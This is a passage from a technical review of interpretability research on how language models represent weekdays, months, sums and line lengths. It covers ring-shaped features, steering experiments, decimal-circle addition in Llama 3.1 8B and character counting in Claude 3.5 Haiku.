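Here v and c define a line across the plane, and s is the typical size (root mean square) of v · f + c. The index is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around any such line, with ε = 0.1. If two features are never active together and each accounts for half of the points, a band along one axis contains at least half of the points. Seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a ring, have an index of 2/7, or 29%, because no band this thin can hold three of them. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

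### Finding rings with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle only as a group of latents. Two latents that span the plane would usually both have to be active to rebuild a point on the ring, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. Engels and colleagues argued that the autoencoder will instead learn many latents pointing to different parts of the ring, with similar directions for neighbouring parts. Their search has three steps:

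1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. The simplest version links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster.
2. Rebuild the activations using only the latents in one cluster, ignoring inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Project the result onto pairs of principal components, and look for shapes by eye or with the two indices.

Opposite sides of a ring have very different directions, so the simple version has to connect them through a chain of neighbours.

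They applied the search to published autoencoders for GPT-2 and to their own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. Both models had rings of weekdays and months in calendar order, and GPT-2 also had a curve for the years of the 20th century. The ring usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, which also set the ring's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

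Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the product of S and 1 − M. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranks are more a check on the indices than a blind discovery. When they combined the indices differently, months fell to 105th. Few other high-ranking clusters had an obvious meaning, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

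### Changing the day on the circle

To find out whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about chance, so a model can have the rings without being able to calculate with them.

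In the two larger models, the researchers took the activation at the starting day or month and reduced it to its five main components. They then fitted a linear map from those components to a circle of period 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on this ideal circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. They used only the label "Thursday" to choose the point and did not copy the activation from a real run on Thursday. They repeated this for every other possible starting day or month in each question, which gave 294 weekday tests and 1,584 month tests.

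In the early layers of both models, setting the point on the circle to match a new day or month had almost as much effect as copying the whole activation from a run with that day or month, especially for weekdays. Setting the point usually worked better than copying all five components. Its effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token.

With the circle fitted directly at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer ended up an average of 2.58 points ahead of the old one in the model's raw scores. With the plane found by the autoencoder, the lead was 2.01. The autoencoder's plane also worked at layer 6, with a lead of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no effect there. This suggests that the autoencoder found a more stable version of the feature. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that the answer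 depended mainly on the angle.

These tests show that the circle alone can carry the starting day. Because the tests average out everything else, they don't show that the models normally rely on the circle alone or add days by rotating it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, does such sums with decimal circles.

### Distances within a concept

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two of them. Dates of the year, for example, form a circle on which 31 December and 1 January are one day apart, and years form a line. Their theory rests on two hypotheses.

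The first is that each value z corresponds to exactly one unit vector φ(z) in the model's activations, and that φ is continuous. It follows that the vectors have the same topology as the concept, so a circle of dates becomes a closed loop, however bent. The other hypothesis concerns values that are close together. It says that the cosine similarity of their vectors is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the values, and that g falls as the distance grows. For unit vectors,

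‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) · d²

because g(0) = 1. A short step in the concept is therefore a proportionally short step in the activations, and adding up many short steps gives

length of path in activations = √(−2g′(0)) × length of path in concept

Modell and colleagues tested this on embeddings of dates from an OpenAI model. Distances along the loop correlated with calendar distances at 0.97. In GPT-2, years were in nearly perfect order, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. The researchers chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the log scale is a reasonable description of the data but not a confirmed prediction.

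The theory describes the shape a concept should have, given the right distances, but it does not explain how training gives a model those distances. It also predicts little about seven separate weekdays, because they correspond to seven points with no continuous path joining them. The length formula does not apply unless the concept includes times between the days.

### Symmetry in the text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues look for the distances in the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, they study word embeddings, which learn from how often words appear near each other. If P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_i is how often i occurs at all, such embeddings approximate the main patterns in the matrix

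M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mostly on how far apart they are. April is related to May in much the same way as October is to November. Write C(d) for the entry for months d apart. Multiplying the matrix by a wave that repeats once a year then gives the same wave, only rescaled:

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ₁ cos(2πi/12), where λ₁ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πd/12)

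A pattern that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the embeddings are built from the eigenvectors with the largest λ. Sines work in the same way as cosines, so the month t lies, up to an overall scale, at

(√λ₁ cos(2πt/12), √λ₁ sin(2πt/12), √λ₂ cos(4πt/12), √λ₂ sin(4πt/12), …)

The first two coordinates form the ring. This once-a-year circle is the widest. For example, if C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, then λ₁ is 1.98, λ₂ is 0.98 and λ₃ is 0.61. The faster waves bend the circle out of its plane, which fits Modell and colleagues' finding that Mistral's weekday and month rings weave up and down when plotted in three dimensions.

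Karkada and colleagues removed every month-to-month entry from the co-occurrence matrix for Wikipedia's 25,000 most common words, then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in the right order (leaving out May, which has other meanings). They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", and these words link the months. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

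*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) found the same ring in a small autoencoder that compressed lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The network benefits from storing related words in similar directions because "December" then helps reconstruct "Christmas". The ring also depends on how tightly the network has to compress. With 12 artificial features that had cyclic correlations, the ring appeared when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the network arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

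The co-occurrence theory explains more than the distance-based theory because it derives the ring from how often words appear together, which can be measured in the text. However, its proofs apply to word embeddings, and the evidence that it extends to transformers is that their rings have a similar shape. Neither theory requires a model to have activations that lie between those for Monday and Tuesday.

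### Steering along the ring

A straight line between two days cuts across the ring, so it matters for steering whether the points in between mean anything. The interpretability company Goodfire argues in *The World Inside Neural Networks* that steering should follow the curve instead.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve, a cubic spline, through the seven averages.

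They fitted another curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of eight probabilities, one for each weekday and one for everything else. To measure the distance between two such lists, p and q, they used

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

They did the same for months and, with open curves, for letters and ages. In the table, the match is the correlation between distances in the activations and distances along the output curve. The departure measures how far the outputs move away from that curve during steering, so lower values are better.

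| Concept | Match, along curve | Match, straight line | Departure, along curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve moved the most likely answer smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering along a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours and sometimes shifted it to unrelated words.

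Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. For weekdays, the resulting path was closer to the activation curve (R² = 0.77) than a straight line was (R² = 0.42). They conclude that the shapes of the activations and the behaviour reflect the same underlying concept.

This is good evidence that steering along the curve works better than steering along a straight line. It is weaker evidence that the points between the days mean something, because the output curve is also an interpolation between seven averages. An output close to that curve is not necessarily one that the model would produce without steering.

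### Seven stable states

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve but steered much earlier, changing the activation at the weekday in layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. They avoided questions about weekdays because making the model choose one of seven words could itself make the code look discrete.

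In Llama 3.1 8B, equal steps around the ring barely changed the output near each weekday but changed it a lot between one weekday and the next. This contrast became sharper from layer to layer.

To map this in more detail, they calculated how much a tiny change to the layer-2 activation h₂ changes the layer-28 activation h₂₈:

sensitivity = ‖∂h₂₈/∂h₂‖

This is the size of the whole matrix of derivatives, so it covers changes in every direction. Gupta and colleagues calculated it at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, reaching 1.6 times the ring's radius. The map had seven low-sensitivity regions, each centred on a weekday and extending outwards like a spoke. Earlier studies had found that the activations a model naturally produces tend to lie in such regions. Gupta and colleagues therefore interpret the map as seven separate states, with activations the model does not normally produce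 between them.

The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model is at points between weekdays than at the weekdays themselves.

| Direction of change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
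| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong along the ring in Llama and Mistral, modest in other directions, and nearly absent in GPT-2 XL. The output scores for the weekday names account for part of it, since the pattern weakened but kept its seven peaks when Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output. They also accept that nobody fully understands what causes stable regions, so low sensitivity suggests but does not prove that a state is natural.

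### What might lie between Monday and Tuesday

If the arcs between weekdays have a meaning, some text should produce activations there, and text that mentions a time of day is an obvious candidate. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous code for time.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama with sentences that combined 22 clock times with each weekday. The shifts were in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the information about the hour lay outside the plane of the ring.

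They also steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along a separate direction, which runs from early to late, changed the prediction by 1.1 to 1.8 hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day along this separate direction rather than between weekdays on the circle.

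A point between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers tested this with sentences ranging from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to the reverse, using every pair of weekdays. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved from one day straight towards the centre of the ring, rather than around it towards the other day, and the average radius shrank by 21 to 27%. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same result for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close together to separate cleanly, which leaves some doubt about the arcs between them, the ones that matter most here.

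Finally, the researchers took 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third to fit the ring's plane and analysed the rest. At first, activations seemed to fill the arcs between days, because those for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. The researchers then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven clear clusters. This suggests that the preceding text mostly shifts all seven days together rather than moving one towards the next. Because every excerpt ended with the day's name, the test could not detect any effect of later words, such as "night" in "Monday night".

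### Why the layer matters

Steering near the end of the network is likely to look smooth whether or not the intermediate points mean anything. If the remaining layers are roughly linear, an activation halfway between the averages for Monday and Tuesday gives each of those answers a score halfway between its values at the two averages, so the probability shifts gradually from one day to the other. After a change at layer 2, many nonlinear layers can still pull the activation back towards a familiar day or push it on to the next. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the geometry would be fully formed, but this also placed their test close to the output.

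To check that their different prompts were not responsible, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering the starting day at layer 2 again produced steps, and steering the last token at layer 28 produced a smooth change. However, these two tests differ in more than the layer, because the ring at the starting day represents the day in the question and the ring at the last token represents the answer. At layer 2, a classifier on the last token identified the answer no better than chance. Steering the starting day worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and had stopped working by layer 22, while steering the last token began to work only after layer 18. Early and late layers therefore can't be compared cleanly at any single position.

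The two sets of results are compatible. Following the curve is a good way to change the model's answer gradually, while the tests at the weekday itself favour seven separate states. Weekdays may be an unusually discrete case, because the language has only seven names for them. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour next, where a model could plausibly need intermediate values.

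## How Llama 3.1 works out "six months after August"

One can find the month six months after August by rotation or by addition. On a circle of 12 months, August is at 240 degrees, and turning another 180 degrees for six months gives 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, the position of February. To use addition, one counts August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts month 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses addition, with the same mechanism it uses for "6 + 8 =", although it has a ring of months and could in principle rotate.

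### Accuracy drops after December

Feucht and colleagues asked the model about every starting month with every offset (the number of months to add) from 1 to 24. They did the same for weekdays and for hours on the 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. The last two columns of the table split all the questions by whether the answer falls after the end of the starting year, week or day.

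| Task | Offsets within one cycle | Offsets in the second cycle | Answer in the same cycle | Answer in a later cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

The model correctly answered all 66 month questions whose answers fell in the same year. It got about two thirds right when the offset was at most 12 and the answer fell past December, as in "six months after August". It got only 31% right when the month's number and the offset added up to more than 24.

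A rotation has no start or end, so four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. The drop on questions that pass December therefore suggests that the model counts from January, although those questions also have larger offsets on average. The model also doesn't seem to have a general method for sums that wrap around at 12, since it did worse when asked directly for (a + b) mod 12 than on the month questions.

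### Where the month and the offset meet

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues trained causal subspaces for the starting month, the offset and the answer, all at the last token of the question. For example, they ran the model on "two months after April" and replaced the contents of the starting-month subspace with those from "six months after October". If the subspace encodes the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October.

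The swaps pointed to the MLP in layer 18. The table shows how often swaps just before and just after that MLP produced the intended answer.

| Task | Starting value, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower after the MLP than before it, so the month and the offset enter this MLP separately, and it combines them. In plain sums, the two numbers are harder to separate even before the MLP, perhaps because earlier layers have begun to combine them.

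Other patching experiments showed that attention copies the offset to the last token around layer 15 and the starting month or day slightly later. Patching the month or day at its original token has no effect after about layer 17.

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the ring itself and found one at the starting month's token throughout the network. At the last token, they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This is only weak evidence against rotation at layer 18, because their probe used only the five directions with the most variance. In an earlier case, Engels and colleagues could not see a ring for the answer in the top two such directions. It appeared only after they subtracted the effects of the starting day and the offset.

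### Swapping sums and months

A stronger test is to move the result of one task into another. If the model treats "six months after August" as 8 + 6, its result at layer 18 should be interchangeable with the result of "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces for sums and months, which together span at most 24 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, and copied only that part from one task's prompt into the other's.

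Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question tended to make the model answer February, whatever the question was. For months, such transfers worked about as often as the model correctly answered ordinary questions with the same totals. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time. The model did not answer the month questions with the number 14, so the transfer was not simply carrying over a finished output token.

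In the reverse transfer, copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14. Transfers of this kind produced the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never made a month more likely. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. These totals are the same point on a 12-month circle, so that circle alone could not have carried the result.

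The transfer also revealed the correct total in 63% of interventions on month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the total is 30. In these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. This fits the pattern in the accuracy figures, because totals of up to 12 don't wrap past December. Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers convert 14 into February.

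Nobody yet knows why some answers were 100 too high. Copying the result of "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes made 114 the more likely of the two. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the copied activation doesn't specify a hundreds digit because questions about months never require one. This is plausible because the periods they found for sums all divide 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle. Ordinary addition must therefore use some other information to distinguish them, which the activation copied from a month question may lack.

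### Twenty-eight neurons for several tasks

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at layer 18 only on plain sums and found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to months, weekdays and hours, the totals again formed circles with decimal periods. The table shows August plus six on the four smallest circles.

| Period | 8 | 6 | Total | Numbers at the same point |
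|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14 and so on |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 and so on |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34, 54 and so on |

To find the 28 neurons that perform this addition, each tied to one of these periods, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lay inside the answer subspace for a task:

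ω = ‖R d‖ / ‖d‖

Here d is the output vector and R projects it onto the subspace. A vector entirely inside the subspace would score 1, and a random one would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.4 by eye, which selected 28 neurons for sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Every neuron selected for hours, months or weekdays was also selected for sums, except one for hours. The sum neurons that were not selected for months and weekdays had long periods, which are hardly needed for small totals.

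Individual neurons respond in much the same way across tasks. One neuron with period 10 responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". Another, with period 5, shows how multiplication inside the MLP can help the model add. This neuron multiplies two values. In the hours task, one value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. Their product is large when both conditions hold, as in "six hours after 15:00". A large product therefore indicates that the total leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five.

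For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the six neurons with period 5 add up to a vector at the angle for 22, which on this circle is also the angle for 2. The outputs of the neurons with periods 2, 10 and 20 also point to the correct angles in their own planes, while the neurons with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive on this question.

Feucht and colleagues then switched off either all 28 neurons or the rest of the layer's MLP. The table gives accuracy for offsets within one cycle.

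| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The neurons account for most of what this MLP contributes to the answers. Switching them off also reduced accuracy on rephrased questions about deadlines, birthdays and flights. But accuracy stayed well above chance without them, so the model must have other ways to get some of the answers.

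Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's account of the same work, suggests that sharing arises because a network has limited parameters and benefits from reusing them. Evidence from the related Llama 3 8B suggests that reuse extends to other ways of posing a sum. Naganna and colleagues took sums that the model solved in one format, such as code, but not in another, such as a word problem. They copied the activations of the neurons shared by all formats from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected over 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. But those activations come from the second half of the network, so they may have carried over the answer itself.

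### How much do the circles control?

The patching experiments show that the model has a total of 14, but they do not show that the decimal circles carry it. Feucht and colleagues tested this by steering. For each period T, they measured the activation's distance r from the centre of the circle and moved it to the point for a new total n:

α r (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

With α = 1, this would change the angle and keep the natural distance, but the researchers used α = 10, which put the activation ten times further from the centre than normal. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, steering moved the probability to the intended answers in all four tasks, although the probes were trained only on sums. But results varied between questions even at α = 10, and steering largely failed for "three months after January".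 Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, repeated the experiment independently and got the intended answer in 65% of month cases and 55% of weekday cases. In a further test of different strengths, the best setting was α = 5, which is still several times the natural strength. It raised the success rate for months to 79%, from 66% at α = 10.

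One reason may be that the model stores the total in more than one place. When Yudin removed all 12 probe directions at layer 18, accuracy fell only from 66% to 62% on months and from 69% to 67% on weekdays. New probes then found similar circles in the remaining dimensions. If these copies still represent the original total, steering one circle has to outweigh their effect. However, Yudin also reports that removing 12 directions found by freshly trained probes at the same layer cut weekday accuracy to about 25%, and does not explain the difference. It is therefore unclear how much the model duplicates the total.

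Weekdays add a further complication because they have no standard numbering. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into sums, the model's numbers fitted a count in which Monday is 5. In the steering experiments, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They call this messy and do not claim to understand it, but the two counts may be the same. If Monday is 5, then Saturday to the following Friday run from 10 to 16. For weekdays, they steered only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, on which 10 to 16 lie at the same points as 0 to 6.

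Further training seems to strengthen the decimal code. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the same month questions in two ways, with ordinary training on the right answers and with training aimed directly at the geometry. Both methods sharpened the decimal circles at layer 18 but not the circles with other periods.

It is less clear how widely the mechanism occurs. The detailed evidence comes from one model and covers only questions that require counting forwards, not "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September?" In preliminary tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, Yudin found strong probes only for periods 2 and 100.

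### Why changing the ring still changes the answer

Engels and colleagues had shown that moving a month or weekday around its ring changes a model's answer. That result is compatible with decimal addition because they changed the starting value before the model did the calculation. Suppose someone moves August to October on the input ring. If the model adds by rotating around the ring, it starts at 300 degrees, adds 180 and reaches 120 degrees, the point for April. If it adds in base 10, it reads October as 10, gets 16 and converts that to April. Both methods give April, so the intervention shows that the model reads the month from the ring, but not how it adds six.

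The timing also fits. When Engels and colleagues changed the ring, the effect on the model's answer disappeared around layers 15 to 17, just before layer 18, where Llama 3.1 8B does the addition. Before layer 18's MLP, the model has to convert the month's position on the ring into a position on each decimal circle. A linear map cannot do this from the ring's two coordinates alone, because it can only stretch, squash or rotate the ring, which would still repeat every 12 months. The MLPs between the early layers and layer 18 could make the conversion, but neither study traced it.

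A ring reappears after the addition, once the model has turned the total back into a month or day. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along a ring at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, so they were changing an answer the model had already computed.

Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B represents the answer on a ring at layer 25, which they took as a sign that the model might use a rotation method such as the Clock algorithm. In Llama 3.1 8B, a ring at that depth is a result of the calculation, not the means of doing it. The same might be true of Mistral 7B, but Feucht and colleagues did not test that model, so it could still find its answers by rotation.

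## Counting characters in a line of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Unlike a month or a number, the length of a line of text doesn't appear as a word in the prompt, so a model that needs it has to calculate it. Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed maximum line width, and models trained on them learn to predict the line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this. Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line on a curve that twists through six dimensions. It detects the end of the line by rotating this curve relative to another that represents the line width.

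### The task

One test prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and stops partway through a line, after "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with the space, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

The model receives only an ID number for each token, which doesn't indicate how many characters the token has. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, subtract the count from that width, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

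Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability at every width. To find the parts of the mechanism, the researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They traced which of its 10 million latents raised or lowered the activity of others on the "aluminum" prompt.

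### Adding up token lengths

Each token's input vector already contains information about its length. Attention heads in the first layers add these lengths up. In a simplified version with one head, the head gives all its attention to the last newline by default, and each later token takes a share α of it. If the newline contributes nothing and a token with ℓ characters contributes ℓ times a fixed vector v, then after j tokens the output is

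α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)v = α · count · v

Because attention weights add up to one, this only works for lines of up to 1/α tokens, or 20 tokens when α = 0.05.

Haiku's heads use a rougher method and specialise in different parts of the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe one head in the first layer (layer 0) that attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens, when its output favours counts from 5 to 20. The head then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight tokens. Once it has stopped attending to the newline, the line is usually about eight tokens long, with about five characters per token, so its output favours a count of 40. The output shifts lower if the tokens it attends to are short and higher if they are long.

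Each head in layer 0 moves the residual stream almost entirely along one direction. But the heads have different directions and become active at different points in the line, so their sum follows a curve. The five most important heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 refine this estimate, and 11 heads from both layers together reach an R² of 0.97. The analysis excludes the MLPs because attention affected the count's representation four times as much.

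### A curve in six dimensions

To see how Haiku represents the character count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages lie along a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the count is represented as a straight line. The probe only requires one direction along which the count increases, and a helix has one too. Another set of probes, which treated each count as a separate class, had a typical error of five characters, so Haiku's count is only approximate.

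Removing the curve's dimensions at a single early layer greatly increased Haiku's prediction errors where the next token was a newline, but had little effect elsewhere. In a more precise test, the researchers changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to another value c:

h_new = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here μ_c is the average activation over all tokens with count c. Making this change only within the six dimensions at three neighbouring early layers was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. Moving the activation along the curve is stronger evidence than removing the dimensions, but the researchers report it for only one prompt.

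### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to represent 150 character counts. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, which removes most differences in length but keeps differences in angle. Measured from the origin, the points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees, however long the line is.

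The opposite solution is to give every count its own perpendicular direction. That would take 150 dimensions for one quantity, and 42 would be no closer to 43 than to 140, so a small counting error would be as harmful as a large one. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar, separates more distant ones, and allows all the vectors to have about the same length.

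The compromise has a side effect. Suppose the 150 counts form a closed loop, and each should resemble only its close neighbours. The matrix of desired similarities then depends only on the distance between counts, like the co-occurrence matrix for months, so its eigenvectors are again waves. The best code in five dimensions keeps a constant and two circles, with one and two turns around the loop. If all five dimensions have equal weight, the similarity of two counts that are d characters apart is

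s(d) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5, where θ = 360° × d/150

The cosine similarity between the vectors for two character counts falls from 1 when the counts are identical to 0 when they differ by 30 and −0.25 when they differ by about 44, then rises to 0.2 at a difference of 75. It rises because five dimensions are too few for all distant counts to be perpendicular. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing. They found it in Haiku's average activations, in the probes and in the directions of the latents. On a three-dimensional plot, it appears as ripples in the curve.

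The curve is therefore closely related to the Fourier features that models use for numbers. Waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as any set of that many directions can. The fit is imperfect partly because Haiku distinguishes large counts less sharply than small ones.

Gurnee and colleagues call this shape optimal under a simple model of the trade-off. They simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its close neighbours and repelling the others. The points settled into a similar rippled curve. In Haiku, the similarity peaks become narrower and the ripples stronger from layer to layer, as the theory predicts. These results show that a rippled curve is a good solution to the trade-off, but they don't show that the trade-off caused Haiku to learn one.

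### Rotating the count against the line width

Haiku represents the line width on a second curve, at the newline tokens. To detect the end of a line, it compares the character count i at the current token with the line width k at an earlier newline. Attention heads called boundary heads make this comparison through their queries and keys.

If both quantities lay on straight lines, the dot product of query and key would be proportional to i × k. It would increase steadily with both numbers and give no signal that they were close. On a circle, the comparison is easy. If i is at angle ωi and k at angle ωk, and the head first rotates the count by ωε, the dot product is

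cos(ω(k − i − ε))

This is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. The same method works on a curve made of several circles, because a linear map can rotate each circle by its own angle. It would not work on most curves with many bends, because a linear map cannot slide them along themselves.

The probe vectors for count and width match this description. In the residual stream, the vectors for equal values are the most similar, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that after a boundary head's query and key matrices transform the vectors, the highest similarity is nearly 1 and occurs between a count and a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

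A single boundary head can't reliably distinguish how many characters remain. One, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and each head is most sensitive over a different range. Their summed outputs form a curve that separates all the values, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions. Removing those two dimensions increased errors, again mainly at newlines, and changing the number of characters remaining changed the prediction on the "aluminum" prompt.

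It is still unclear how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest one or an average weighted toward recent lines.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the network, Haiku combines the space left on the line, r, with the length ℓ of the word it is likely to write next. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of r and ℓ up to 15 and found that Haiku represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only slight curvature.

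This arrangement makes the decision linear. Because the two quantities are at right angles, they act as separate coordinates (r, ℓ), where r is the number of characters remaining and ℓ is the number the next word needs. If they shared a direction, adding them would mix them up. The model should break the line when ℓ − r is positive. For example, eight characters remain after "called". The word "aluminum" needs nine, including the space, so ℓ − r is 1 and the model should start a new line. The word "tin" needs four, so ℓ − r is −4 and the line continues.

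The researchers fitted a flat boundary to the averages and applied it to individual tokens in real text. The boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning a randomly chosen place with a line break scored higher than one without a break 91% of the time. Some errors come from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word. The boundary also leaves out part of the mechanism, because some words take several tokens and the model has to account for the later ones too.

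The researchers compared Haiku's predictions for the same text with and without newlines. They found no sign that it shifts probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit on the line, though it could in principle do so.

### Inputs that make the model miscount

The heads that measure line width normally attend from one newline to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of them also attend to @@, a symbol pair that appears in git diffs, which list changes to source code. In a diff, the text after @@ can be the natural place to start counting, so the researchers expected @@ to disrupt the count in ordinary prose.

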